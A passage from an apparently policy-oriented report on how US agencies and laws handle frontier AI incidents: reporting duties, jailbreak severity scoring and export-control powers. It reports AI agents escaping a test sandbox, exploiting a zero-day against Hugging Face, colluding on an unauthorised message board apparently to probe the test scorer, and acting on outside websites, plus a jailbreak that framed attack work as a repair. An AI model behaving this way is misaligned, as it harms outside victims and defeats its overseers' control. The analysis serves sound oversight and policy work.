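On paper, the order rules out mandatory licensing, "preclearance" and "permitting" requirements, and a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule.

The disclaimer, however, limits only what officials can base on that one section, and a later section preserves any authority that a department already has by law. Commerce could therefore require an export licence for a model without contradicting the order, if its export-control powers allow it. A developer could not rely on the disclaimer in court either, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

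The lawyers at HSF Kramer argue that this makes the framework voluntary only in name, because the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out. Anthropic's experience makes the threat credible, but it also suggests that taking part may not protect a company. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials on the risks, and it received the letter anyway. Fear of export controls is then a weaker reason to take part, although a developer might still expect worse treatment if it refused.

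Companies also face milder pressure to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order contains no penalties for staying out, but that companies that do may find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity resources or be chosen as trusted partners. Any large customer can offer incentives like these. They would matter a lot to a company that sells to the Pentagon and little to others.

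OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the best early test of the two claims. According to HSF Kramer, Politico reported on 25 June that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release, starting with a small group of approved organisations while officials evaluated security concerns. OpenAI did this the next day, though its chief executive disliked the idea of the government choosing customers.

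Several facts support the view that this was a licence in practice. OpenAI accepted a restriction it did not want, when its main competitor's two best models had been off for almost two weeks. An administration official had told reporters that models at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. The arrangement also closely resembled the framework's fourth step, and came five weeks before the framework was due and without any public finding that GPT-5.6 was a covered model.

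However, the government asked OpenAI rather than ordering it, and no account says that officials threatened the company with export controls. OpenAI released its model on a limited basis the day after the request became public, so from that point the government held it for far less than 30 days. OpenAI may also have agreed because it shared the security concerns or wanted to stay on good terms with a customer. Since it didn't refuse, nobody found out what the consequences of refusing would have been.

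On balance, the episode suggests that in late June a leading developer could not comfortably refuse. It is weaker evidence about the framework the agencies finished later, which might have made the process more predictable or might only have formalized the same pressure. If a developer declined to take part and released a highly capable model without consequences, that would be strong evidence that the framework is voluntary.

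The stronger complaint may be that developers got the burdens of a licence without its protections. An applicant for a conventional licence can usually read the criteria and ask for a decision, and a refusal comes with reasons the applicant can challenge. OpenAI, by contrast, had a request whose criteria were not public, and customers could not tell when the second stage of the release would come.

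### The October 2026 key practices

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for managing AI control incidents. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in National Law Review, calls this the first government effort to provide such information on agentic systems. The guidance is the most detailed public plan to come out of the summer's incidents, and it is written for the companies that train and test agents.

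The advice on preparation assumes that a capable agent will find any weakness in a company's controls. It calls for developers to rehearse their response, give outsiders a way to report trouble, and start a training run or test only when their leadership finds the risk acceptable. NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can learn from near-misses without anyone being hurt, as airlines do, but only if they are willing to record them.

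Once an incident begins, the developer should stop the activity, pause similar agents, and preserve the records investigators will need to reconstruct what happened. It should also check whether other agents took part or had the same fault. People should verify the important facts with help from AI models from a different family than the one under investigation, because a closely related model might share the fault and miss the evidence.

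The advice on recovery contains the clearest test for ending a restriction in any of these documents. As National Law Review summarises it, a developer should restart only after confirming that its monitoring and shutdown controls work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident. It should then document the decision, including the remaining risk. Under the guidance, the company that had the incident decides whether it has passed. A government could adapt the test for its own restrictions and have an independent laboratory do the checking.

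Reporting goes in several directions:

- The developer notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including organisations that were only a route to the final target.
- It files the reports that existing law requires, including any due to CISA or law enforcement.
- It then voluntarily gives CAISSI, the renamed federal testing centre, and the NSA's equivalent centre the details specific to AI, such as what the agent did without permission and why.
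- It shares information with the public when and where required, and on the timetable that applies.

NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity score to future work and, for now, advise each developer to set its own indicators and scoring. Two companies could score the same event differently, so an official with a report from each would not know which to deal with first. The cyberattack scale can partly fill the gap when an agent breaks into somebody's network, but it is much less helpful when an agent has escaped its limits and done no visible harm yet.

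Victims get less help than developers. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argued that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly thirty cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, but that, based on his own tally, there were probably more than eighty. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Those affected included Australia's Medicare portal and the US State Department, neither of which was training or testing an agent at the time.

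His company sells security services, so he has an interest in convincing potential victims that they need more protection. He is also a little unfair, since under the practices developers should notify affected organisations and share timelines with their response teams. But the practices contain no instructions for the staff of an organisation that receives such a notice, so a hospital or agency has to rely on general cybersecurity guidance.

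The practices are the federal government's most detailed guidance on AI incidents, but they would not have applied to the fault in Fable 5, which led to the government's most drastic action against a model. They cover only control incidents, in which a model does something it was not instructed to do, and a person who jailbreaks a model is instructing it.

Developers may eventually have to treat the practices as more than suggestions. The National Law Review article predicts that courts and others will use them to judge whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The article comes from a law firm that advises such companies, though voluntary cybersecurity standards have gained force in similar ways.

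### Plans still in preparation

NIST is also revising SP 800-61, its core guidance on responding to computer security incidents. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which could include the jailbreaks that the October practices exclude. NIST also plans a community of specialists to exchange lessons and run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. It has set no deadlines for the revision or the community.

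Participants in its May workshop gave good reasons for the revision. Responders usually contain an attack by disconnecting the affected machine, but this may not stop an agent that holds passwords and permissions for many connected services. Investigators may also fail to reproduce the event, because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov reports. Both problems would slow a government trying to verify a company's account before deciding whether to restrict its model.

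CISA published a broad strategy, *CISA 2030*, in October. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026), it includes national coordination to secure new technologies, among them "superintelligence", but the steps with deadlines concern the agency itself: a review of its core services begins within 60 days, an implementation plan is due within 180 days, and a progress report is due within a year.

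In November CISA followed with guidance for its own staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). The guidance borrows terms from military and intelligence planning. Better briefings would have helped on 12 June, when officials had about a day to form a view of an unfamiliar technical report. But even perfect briefings would not give CISA a say over an export-control letter.

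CISA's CI Fortify initiative, which began in May 2026, is more useful to organisations that might lose a model. It asks critical infrastructure operators to plan how to keep a "minimum viable set of operations" going when internet, telephone, cloud or third-party services are unavailable. CISA published guidance on isolating vital systems in July and was preparing more on recovery in September. CISA officials also urged operators to identify the suppliers they depend on and to test their plans on whole systems, because small tests can give false confidence, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

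The initiative is about cyberattacks and geopolitical crises, and the coverage does not mention the withdrawal of an AI model. Still, a water company that has practised working without its cloud provider will have done much of the preparation for losing an AI supplier. It may not have considered what happens if the cloud keeps running and only the model inside one product becomes unavailable.

Companies have also agreed to voluntary safety principles under the White House Accord of 29 September. The Associated Press says these include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could give officials the outside view of a company's safeguards that they lacked in June, if the company agreed to share the results. President Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it sets no legal penalty for signatories that break their promises, and it doesn't cover companies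 that haven't signed.

The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to make such promises firmer. Its leaders besides Jay Clayton are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Townhall, a conservative outlet that prints the president's announcement, reports that the force's review of incident reporting will cover breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures.

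At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses, and on "model control and accountability". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of incidents. The leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

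Two days later, Clayton said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. He cited Anthropic agents that had submitted incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The New York Times counted twenty such applications between May and August. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. These instructions were reasonable, but officials were still handling incidents by telling one company at a time what to do.

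The force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027 if the deadline is counted from the president's announcement on 4 October. Stan counts from the adoption of the charter, which would give the force until 12 February.

### Comparing the documents

The Action Plan, the Accord and *CISA 2030* set out aims or principles. Four other documents are closer to procedures, and they differ widely on the basic questions.

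| Document | Who decides | Threshold | Evidence | Who receives notice | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan (2016; draft update 2024) | Federal agencies, through a coordination group | Severity levels 0 to 5 | FBI investigation, intelligence analysis, technical findings | Agencies and affected organisations | Imposes no restriction, so has none to lift |
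| CISA's AI playbook (January 2025) | Each company, on whether to share information | An AI-related cyber incident or vulnerability | What the company submits | CISA and its partners | No restriction to lift |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | NSA's director designates; the developer chooses whether to give access | Classified | Classified benchmark | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Early access lasts up to 30 days; no process for removing a designation |
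| Key practices (October 2026) | The developer | The developer's own severity criteria | Records the developer preserves | Affected parties and bodies the law names; NIST and NSA voluntarily | The developer restarts after checking its controls |

In two of the four rows, the decision-maker is a government official, but neither official has the power to withdraw a model. Only one document has a real test for resuming activity, and it leaves that test to the company. An official also can't combine the best cells from each row, because the documents cover different events. For instance, the NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do in an attack, and a model can score very high on it even when its safeguards work perfectly.

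### Whether any document covers a government-ordered restriction

None of these public documents describes how officials can order a restriction on a model that is already on sale. The executive order comes closest because it identifies a class of dangerous models. But its process takes place before release and has no step for faults found later, such as the one Amazon discovered in Fable 5 three days after its release.

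Export-control practice fills part of the gap. According to HSF Kramer, BIS has described "is informed" letters in past guidance as one way to warn a company that its products might be diverted to the wrong users. A company that receives one at least knows which office issued it and can apply for a licence. BIS developed this procedure to control where goods such as chips go, and a company can stop one shipment of those and send the next. The procedure does not cover how to test a jailbreak, whether to restrict one version of a model or all of them, or how to warn the agencies using the model.

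There are good arguments against fixing the technical details of an emergency response in advance. Officials cannot foresee every fault, models change within months, and a detailed plan may be out of date when they need it. A published threshold might also encourage a company to stay just below it. But none of this is a reason to make officials decide during the emergency who tests the model, who calls the other agencies, or when someone must review the restriction.

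Some of these answers may exist in documents that the public cannot see. The voluntary framework is unpublished, CISA's November guidance is internal, and Anthropic has agreed to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. A confidential plan could work well inside the government, but it would help a hospital or a foreign customer less, because they cannot prepare for a procedure they do not know exists. A company would also struggle to show that officials had departed from it.

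The Super Intelligence Force could close the gap, because its remit covers both reporting jailbreaks and using existing powers. Its leaders have so far mostly described the reporting, a way for companies to tell the government that something has gone wrong. In June the government learned of the fault in Fable 5 within three days of the release, without any reporting system, and began improvising after that.

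## Learning of an incident and judging how serious it is

The US government learned of the fault in Fable 5 when Amazon's chief executive raised it on a call. Three US states and the European Union have laws that require developers to report some incidents, but none would have applied to that fault, because it had hurt nobody and the model had not deceived its developer. The laws cover attacks by AI agents somewhat better. Once officials have a report from any source, they must decide how serious the incident is, and in June they had no agreed way to decide this.

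### What developers must report

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three states define a frontier model by the computing power that went into training it, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. They also share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

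- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

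A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. These thresholds are high, and only the clause on deception covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone.

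The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

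A code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Once a provider becomes aware that its model was involved, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within sixty days of resolving the incident.

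| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
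| EU AI Act, with code of practice | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority, such as the police. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois delays some other duties until 2028, including yearly independent audits, which neither of the other states requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not delay the start of incident reporting.

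When a reporting deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. A developer in California can keep investigating and maintain that it has not yet discovered an incident. That is riskier under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, because the 72 hours may already have begun once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. Fines are small in either case. They can reach $1 million per violation in California, according to CalMatters (2025), and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of its revenue.

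It can also be hard to tell which companies the laws cover, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. In late January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53 were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). New York and Illinois partly address this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement naming a first, second and third person to contact. An official who hears of an attack outside working hours will probably find those contacts more useful than the deadline.

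Under the three laws, the reports go to state offices rather than to CAISI or BIS. The state offices may pass them to the federal government but do not have to. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. California must publish anonymised totals from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. A hospital that relies on a model will therefore not learn from these reports that its supplier has had an incident.

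### Voluntary reports and the interests behind them

Officials learn of nearly all jailbreaks through voluntary reports, if they learn of them at all. The Treasury's clearinghouse is for flaws in ordinary software, so it does not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. Under this arrangement, the developer decides which findings are significant enough to report to the government.

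A developer has obvious reasons to describe a fault as minor, but the other possible sources have interests too:

- **Rivals** gain customers if officials restrict a competitor's model. They also have the staff and computing power to find its faults, so their reports may be both self-serving and correct.
- **Customers and investors** may know a model well, and may want either to protect their investment or to gain leverage in a negotiation. Amazon is a customer and an investor, and it resells Anthropic's models.
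- **Researchers and security firms** get attention, payment or new business from a dramatic finding.
- **Victims** usually know what happened on their own systems. They have some reason to describe the attacker as exceptionally capable, since that makes the breach look less like their own fault.
- **Employees** can see what the developer has not disclosed, though one with a grievance may exaggerate.

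California and Illinois protect only those employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Both states also require each large developer to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Officials need information from sources with a stake in the outcome, because hardly anyone else has the access or skill to find these faults. They can ask for evidence that does not depend on trusting the source, such as the exact prompts, the model's full outputs and the number of failed attempts. A government laboratory can then repeat the test. It could also run the same prompts on the reporting company's own models, so that officials quickly learn whether the complaint concerns one product or the whole industry.

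Five other companies reportedly called senior officials on 11 and 12 June, but nobody outside the government can judge how much weight those calls deserve. They would be strong evidence of a weak safeguard if each company had discovered the problem independently, but would add almost nothing if the companies were calling about what Amazon had found.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack from beginning to end, but the disclosure did not identify whose system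 it was.

On 20 July OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own and moved to contain them. A week later the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) described how an OpenAI model had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it was taking a cybersecurity test. Without human direction, the model exploited a flaw unknown to the software's makers and used stolen credentials to run its own commands on Hugging Face's live systems. On 26 August OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood, published their reports. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

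Nobody could have reported OpenAI's involvement to a government before OpenAI knew of it. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines would have fallen as follows:

- **New York and Illinois: 23 July.** A regulator might argue for 19 July, because OpenAI knew that it was running hacking tests and could have read Hugging Face's disclosure on the 16th. The argument would depend on what OpenAI's own logs showed by then. In any case, neither law was in force.
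- **EU code of practice: 25 July**, under the five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market, so OpenAI could argue that an internal test fell outside it. That argument would be weaker if the agents ran on a model already on sale.
- **California: 4 August.** This was the only American deadline in force, and it may not have applied either.

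The best-documented attack by AI agents so far may not have been reportable under California's law, the only state law then in effect, because it may not fit the definition of a critical safety incident. No public account mentions an injury or suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the attack would have to qualify under the clause on deception. METR reported that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. A prosecutor could argue that this subverted OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that avoiding a control is different from deceiving the people who run it, and that the agents were in a test designed to bring out hacking. The second reply seems weaker, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

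A law of this kind, however well written, would not have helped during the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it. Hugging Face, the victim, knew first, but none of the four laws requires victims to report. California does let members of the public report a critical safety incident, and Hugging Face could have tried to do so. But the form must explain why the incident qualifies, which would have been difficult when Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it.

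The quickest way to close that gap would have been to ask every large developer, on the day Hugging Face found the intrusion, whether it had been running agents against outside targets that weekend. Only a handful of companies train models at this level, so somebody with the right contacts could have asked them all in an afternoon. To answer honestly, OpenAI would have had to search its records at once. The search might still have taken several days, but it would have started sooner.

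### Four criteria for a jailbreak

In the draft scale for jailbreaks that followed the June order, Anthropic proposes to score each one on four criteria:

1. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can already do. It scores low if a weaker, widely available model gives the same help, and high if it would significantly speed up even an expert.
2. **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
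3. **Ease of weaponisation** is how little human effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack. One that works on the first or second try scores high, while one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
4. **Discoverability** is how easily someone can obtain the technique. A method that is already circulating online scores high.

The first two measure what an attacker gets, and the other two measure how soon it could cause trouble. Anthropic also divides jailbreaks into "minor" ones, which unlock only requests that its filters block as a precaution; "narrow harmful" ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. It classes all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

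Anthropic called the scale a work in progress on 30 June, and it is unclear whether the partners have since agreed on a final version. The draft has no numbers, no rule for combining the four scores, and no level at which a government should act. Its origin is also a little awkward, because Anthropic wrote it after a dispute in which it mainly argued that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, an argument that would count in its favour under the first criterion. The named partners, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all sell Anthropic's models through their clouds.

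The first criterion is still the right one to start with, because officials restrict a model to deprive attackers of something. If an attacker can get the same exploit code from another company's model within a minute, the restriction deprives them of nothing, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. The comparison is also quick. A laboratory with the prompts can run them on the restricted model and several others in a day or two, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

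A good objection to comparing a model with its competitors is that if developers can excuse a fault by pointing to rival models, none has a reason to improve, and every careless release raises the baseline. The state laws deal with this by choosing a different baseline. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information only if it is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite the same answer from a search engine in its favour, but not from a rival's chatbot.

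Each baseline suits its purpose. Legislators wanted to know which risks a developer should answer for, and a developer should answer for its own even if its rivals are no better. An official deciding whether to switch off one model immediately needs to know what that would change, which depends heavily on rivals' models. If those models give the same dangerous help, the problem is industry-wide and an order to one company won't solve it.

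### Scoring the June bypass twice

Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. The scores below are only illustrative, but they differ greatly between the two accounts of Amazon's technique.

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | Officials' account | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | Weaker models did the same, or else Mythos's full abilities were within reach |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 | One kind of task, or else a general weakness in the safeguards |
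| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 1 | Several manual steps, according to the one outside expert who read Amazon's paper |
| Discoverability | 2 | 2 | Prompts unpublished, but the trick of calling the task a repair was simple |
| **Total out of 12** | **4** | **9** | |

The two sides differ only on the first two rows, because they disagree about whether the technique would have worked on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. If it had worked on one such task, Anthropic's score for capability gain would rise from 0 to 3 and its total to 7. If it had worked on many, the breadth score would also rise, bringing the total to the officials' 9. Testing the technique on harder tasks was therefore the most useful thing anyone could have done on 12 June, but no public account mentions such a test that day.

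The other disputes don't affect the score. If a group linked to China had got into Mythos, that might have justified an order on its own, but it would not make Amazon's technique any more dangerous. What Amodei told officials by phone is relevant to whether they could trust the company to fix the fault. When officials don't judge these points separately, the evidence on one can make a weak case on another seem stronger.

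The example also shows a problem with adding up the scores. The technique gives an attacker nothing, according to Anthropic's account, yet it still gets a third of the possible points for being fairly easy to find and use. Multiplying the scores works better, because Anthropic's account then gives 0 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 0 and the officials' account gives 3 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 18 out of a possible 81. A simpler rule would be to determine capability gain first and score the other three only if it is above zero.

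On 12 June, an honest official could only have written "somewhere from 0 to 3" in the first row. Such a wide range is a reason to order a test immediately, but a much weaker reason to restrict every user indefinitely.

### When nobody instructed the model

These criteria fit AI control incidents poorly. No attacker gains a capability, so there is nothing to compare with other tools. Nobody has to discover a technique or turn it into a weapon, because the agent has already acted. The attack on Hugging Face would get no meaningful discoverability score, but it was plainly more serious than most jailbreaks.

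In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA name two factors that bear on severity: what the agent did without instruction, and how far it affected systems inside or outside the company. Until there is a common score, officials could put these questions to the developer, roughly in order of urgency:

1. Is the agent still running, and has anyone confirmed that the shutdown worked?
2. Has it copied its weights, or found a way to run somewhere the developer isn't watching?
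3. Which passwords and permissions does it hold, and has their owner cancelled them?
4. Whose systems did it reach, and do those people know?
5. How many other agents have the same model, tools and instructions?
6. Did it hide what it was doing, and who noticed first, the developer or the victim?
7. What was it trying to achieve?

Several facts about the Hugging Face incident are worrying. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents a week after the attack had ended. Hundreds of agents took part, so one faulty copy cannot explain it. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. That is less sinister than trying to steal or destroy, but any test with a score could give other agents the same reason to break out. More reassuringly, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and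 datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage to thousands of other organisations.

Most of these answers are in the developer's logs, so officials depend on the company more than they do after a jailbreak, which an outside laboratory can repeat from a page of prompts. An attack by hundreds of agents over three days is hard to repeat, and the independent investigators needed OpenAI's records to reconstruct this one.

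### False alarms and delay

An official who restricts a model too early may take a useful tool from people who did nothing wrong, and one who waits may let an attack continue. As a rough rule, a restriction is worthwhile when the chance that the fault is dangerous, multiplied by the harm it would do each day if it were, exceeds the daily cost of the restriction. If the restriction costs $10 million a day and a dangerous fault would do $100 million of harm a day, the official should act once the chance of danger passes 10%. Nobody can estimate these figures well in an emergency, but making even poor estimates requires the official to consider the cost of the restriction, which the federal scale for cyberattacks leaves out.

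The calculation gives different results for the two kinds of event. When an agent escapes during a test, the developer can stop the test and all similar agents with little harm to anyone else, so C is small and weak evidence is enough. Acting on a fault in a model that is already on sale requires stronger evidence, because a false alarm harms customers from the first hour. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks in its models. If officials withdrew a model for each one, no frontier model would stay on sale for long.

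While a laboratory runs the test, the developer can often take less drastic measures, such as tightening its filters for the kind of request in question or watching for accounts that use the technique. Anthropic proposes to begin such preliminary measures for the worst class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. That condition could cause trouble if the company and the government disagree about severity, as they did in June.

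The threshold for reporting an incident should be much lower than the threshold for restricting a model. An unnecessary report mostly wastes some staff time, although a small office that received thousands could miss the important one. Early reports are incomplete and sometimes wrong, which is the usual argument for a long deadline, but a longer deadline does not fix this. The independent accounts of the Hugging Face attack came out 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents, so even California's fifteen-day deadline would have passed long before the full story was known. All three states let a developer amend its first report, and the EU's code schedules follow-up reports in advance. A short early notice in which the company says what it does not yet know would let officials start testing and warn other possible victims while the investigation continues.

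## Choosing a legal power in the United States

No federal statute plainly allows an agency to order an American company to stop selling a dangerous AI model. Officials who want a model withdrawn have to find a law written for another purpose and argue that it applies. In June the Commerce Department chose export controls, which it can impose quickly and without a hearing. But export controls cover only dealings with foreigners, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies for years that using software over the internet was not an export.

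### The power behind the June letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce authority over American goods, software and technology sent abroad or transferred to foreign persons. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most licence requirements come from a published list of sensitive items, but BIS can also impose them through "is informed" letters like the one Anthropic received. Such letters often come before wider, public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

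Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick cited two provisions in it:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22**, a regulation on military intelligence. BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.
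- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, a section of the 2018 act. It authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license", according to the text in The Straits Times. A manufacturer that ships a few large machines a year can apply for a licence for each buyer, but that is hardly practical for a product that anyone can sign up for in minutes.

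Lutnick did not set out a full legal argument in the letter. To defend all of it, the government would have to establish three claims:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items that the export rules cover.
2. A foreign national who uses one of them over the internet receives an export, or a "release" of controlled technology.
3. The cited provisions allow a licence requirement for every foreign national, whatever their country.

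### Whether a model is a controlled item

The government's legal case is strongest here. The military-intelligence regulation applies to any item subject to the EAR, so BIS does not have to show that a model is on its published list. A model's weights are also a file that someone can copy and hand over, like a confidential blueprint, and Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export law.

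But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce would be treating an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time. The 2018 act defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use some other item, and the EAR use the stricter word "required". A blueprint qualifies because it helps someone build a particular machine, but Lutnick did not identify what Fable 5 helps someone build.

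The EAR list "models" among the forms technology can take, but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, so the drafters are very unlikely to have had chatbots in mind.

Commerce could avoid this difficulty by classifying a model as software, which the rules cover separately. That would create a different problem, because the rule on foreign nationals inside the United States covers only technology and source code, the version of a program that people can read.

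Anthropic could also argue that the EAR exempt software already published. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out". The argument seems weak for Fable 5, because Anthropic sold access to the model and never let the public copy it. But the government would have some trouble rebutting it, because if every conversation with Fable 5 releases the underlying technology, then Anthropic released that technology to the general public on 9 June, which looks a lot like publishing it. The argument could not apply to Mythos 5, because only vetted users had access to it.

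### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, they get text back, and the weights stay on the server. To treat this as an export, the government has to explain what was exported. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, suggests it could be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. The existing rules fit the weights much better than the other two.

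For a foreign national inside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic "released" technology or source code to that person. BIS said in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling an ordinary exchange with a chatbot a release is "a considerable stretch", because the user never sees the weights or the code.

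BIS's treatment of cloud services supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on the BIS website after the June letter.

The government has two serious replies. The first concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models. The government can argue that if a rival can reproduce a model's abilities by questioning it, giving the rival access comes close to giving it the technology.

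Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why a conversation with a model should be a release because the model might be distilled.

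The analogy is imperfect because an engineer with object code has the actual program, while a distiller builds an imitation, and a good imitation might matter more to national security than one recovered program. But distillation takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so the risk of it would justify a limit on bulk use, or on accounts that behave like a rival laboratory's, better than a ban on a Canadian lawyer who asks a few questions a day.

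Rozenshtein raises a stronger argument, that a model's answers can themselves be technology. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user the information needed to build a controlled cyberattack tool, then it has clearly transferred technology to that user. The cloud opinions don't rule this out, because they assume the provider transfers no technology. BIS's list already has an entry for technology used to develop "intrusion software", with an exemption for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents.

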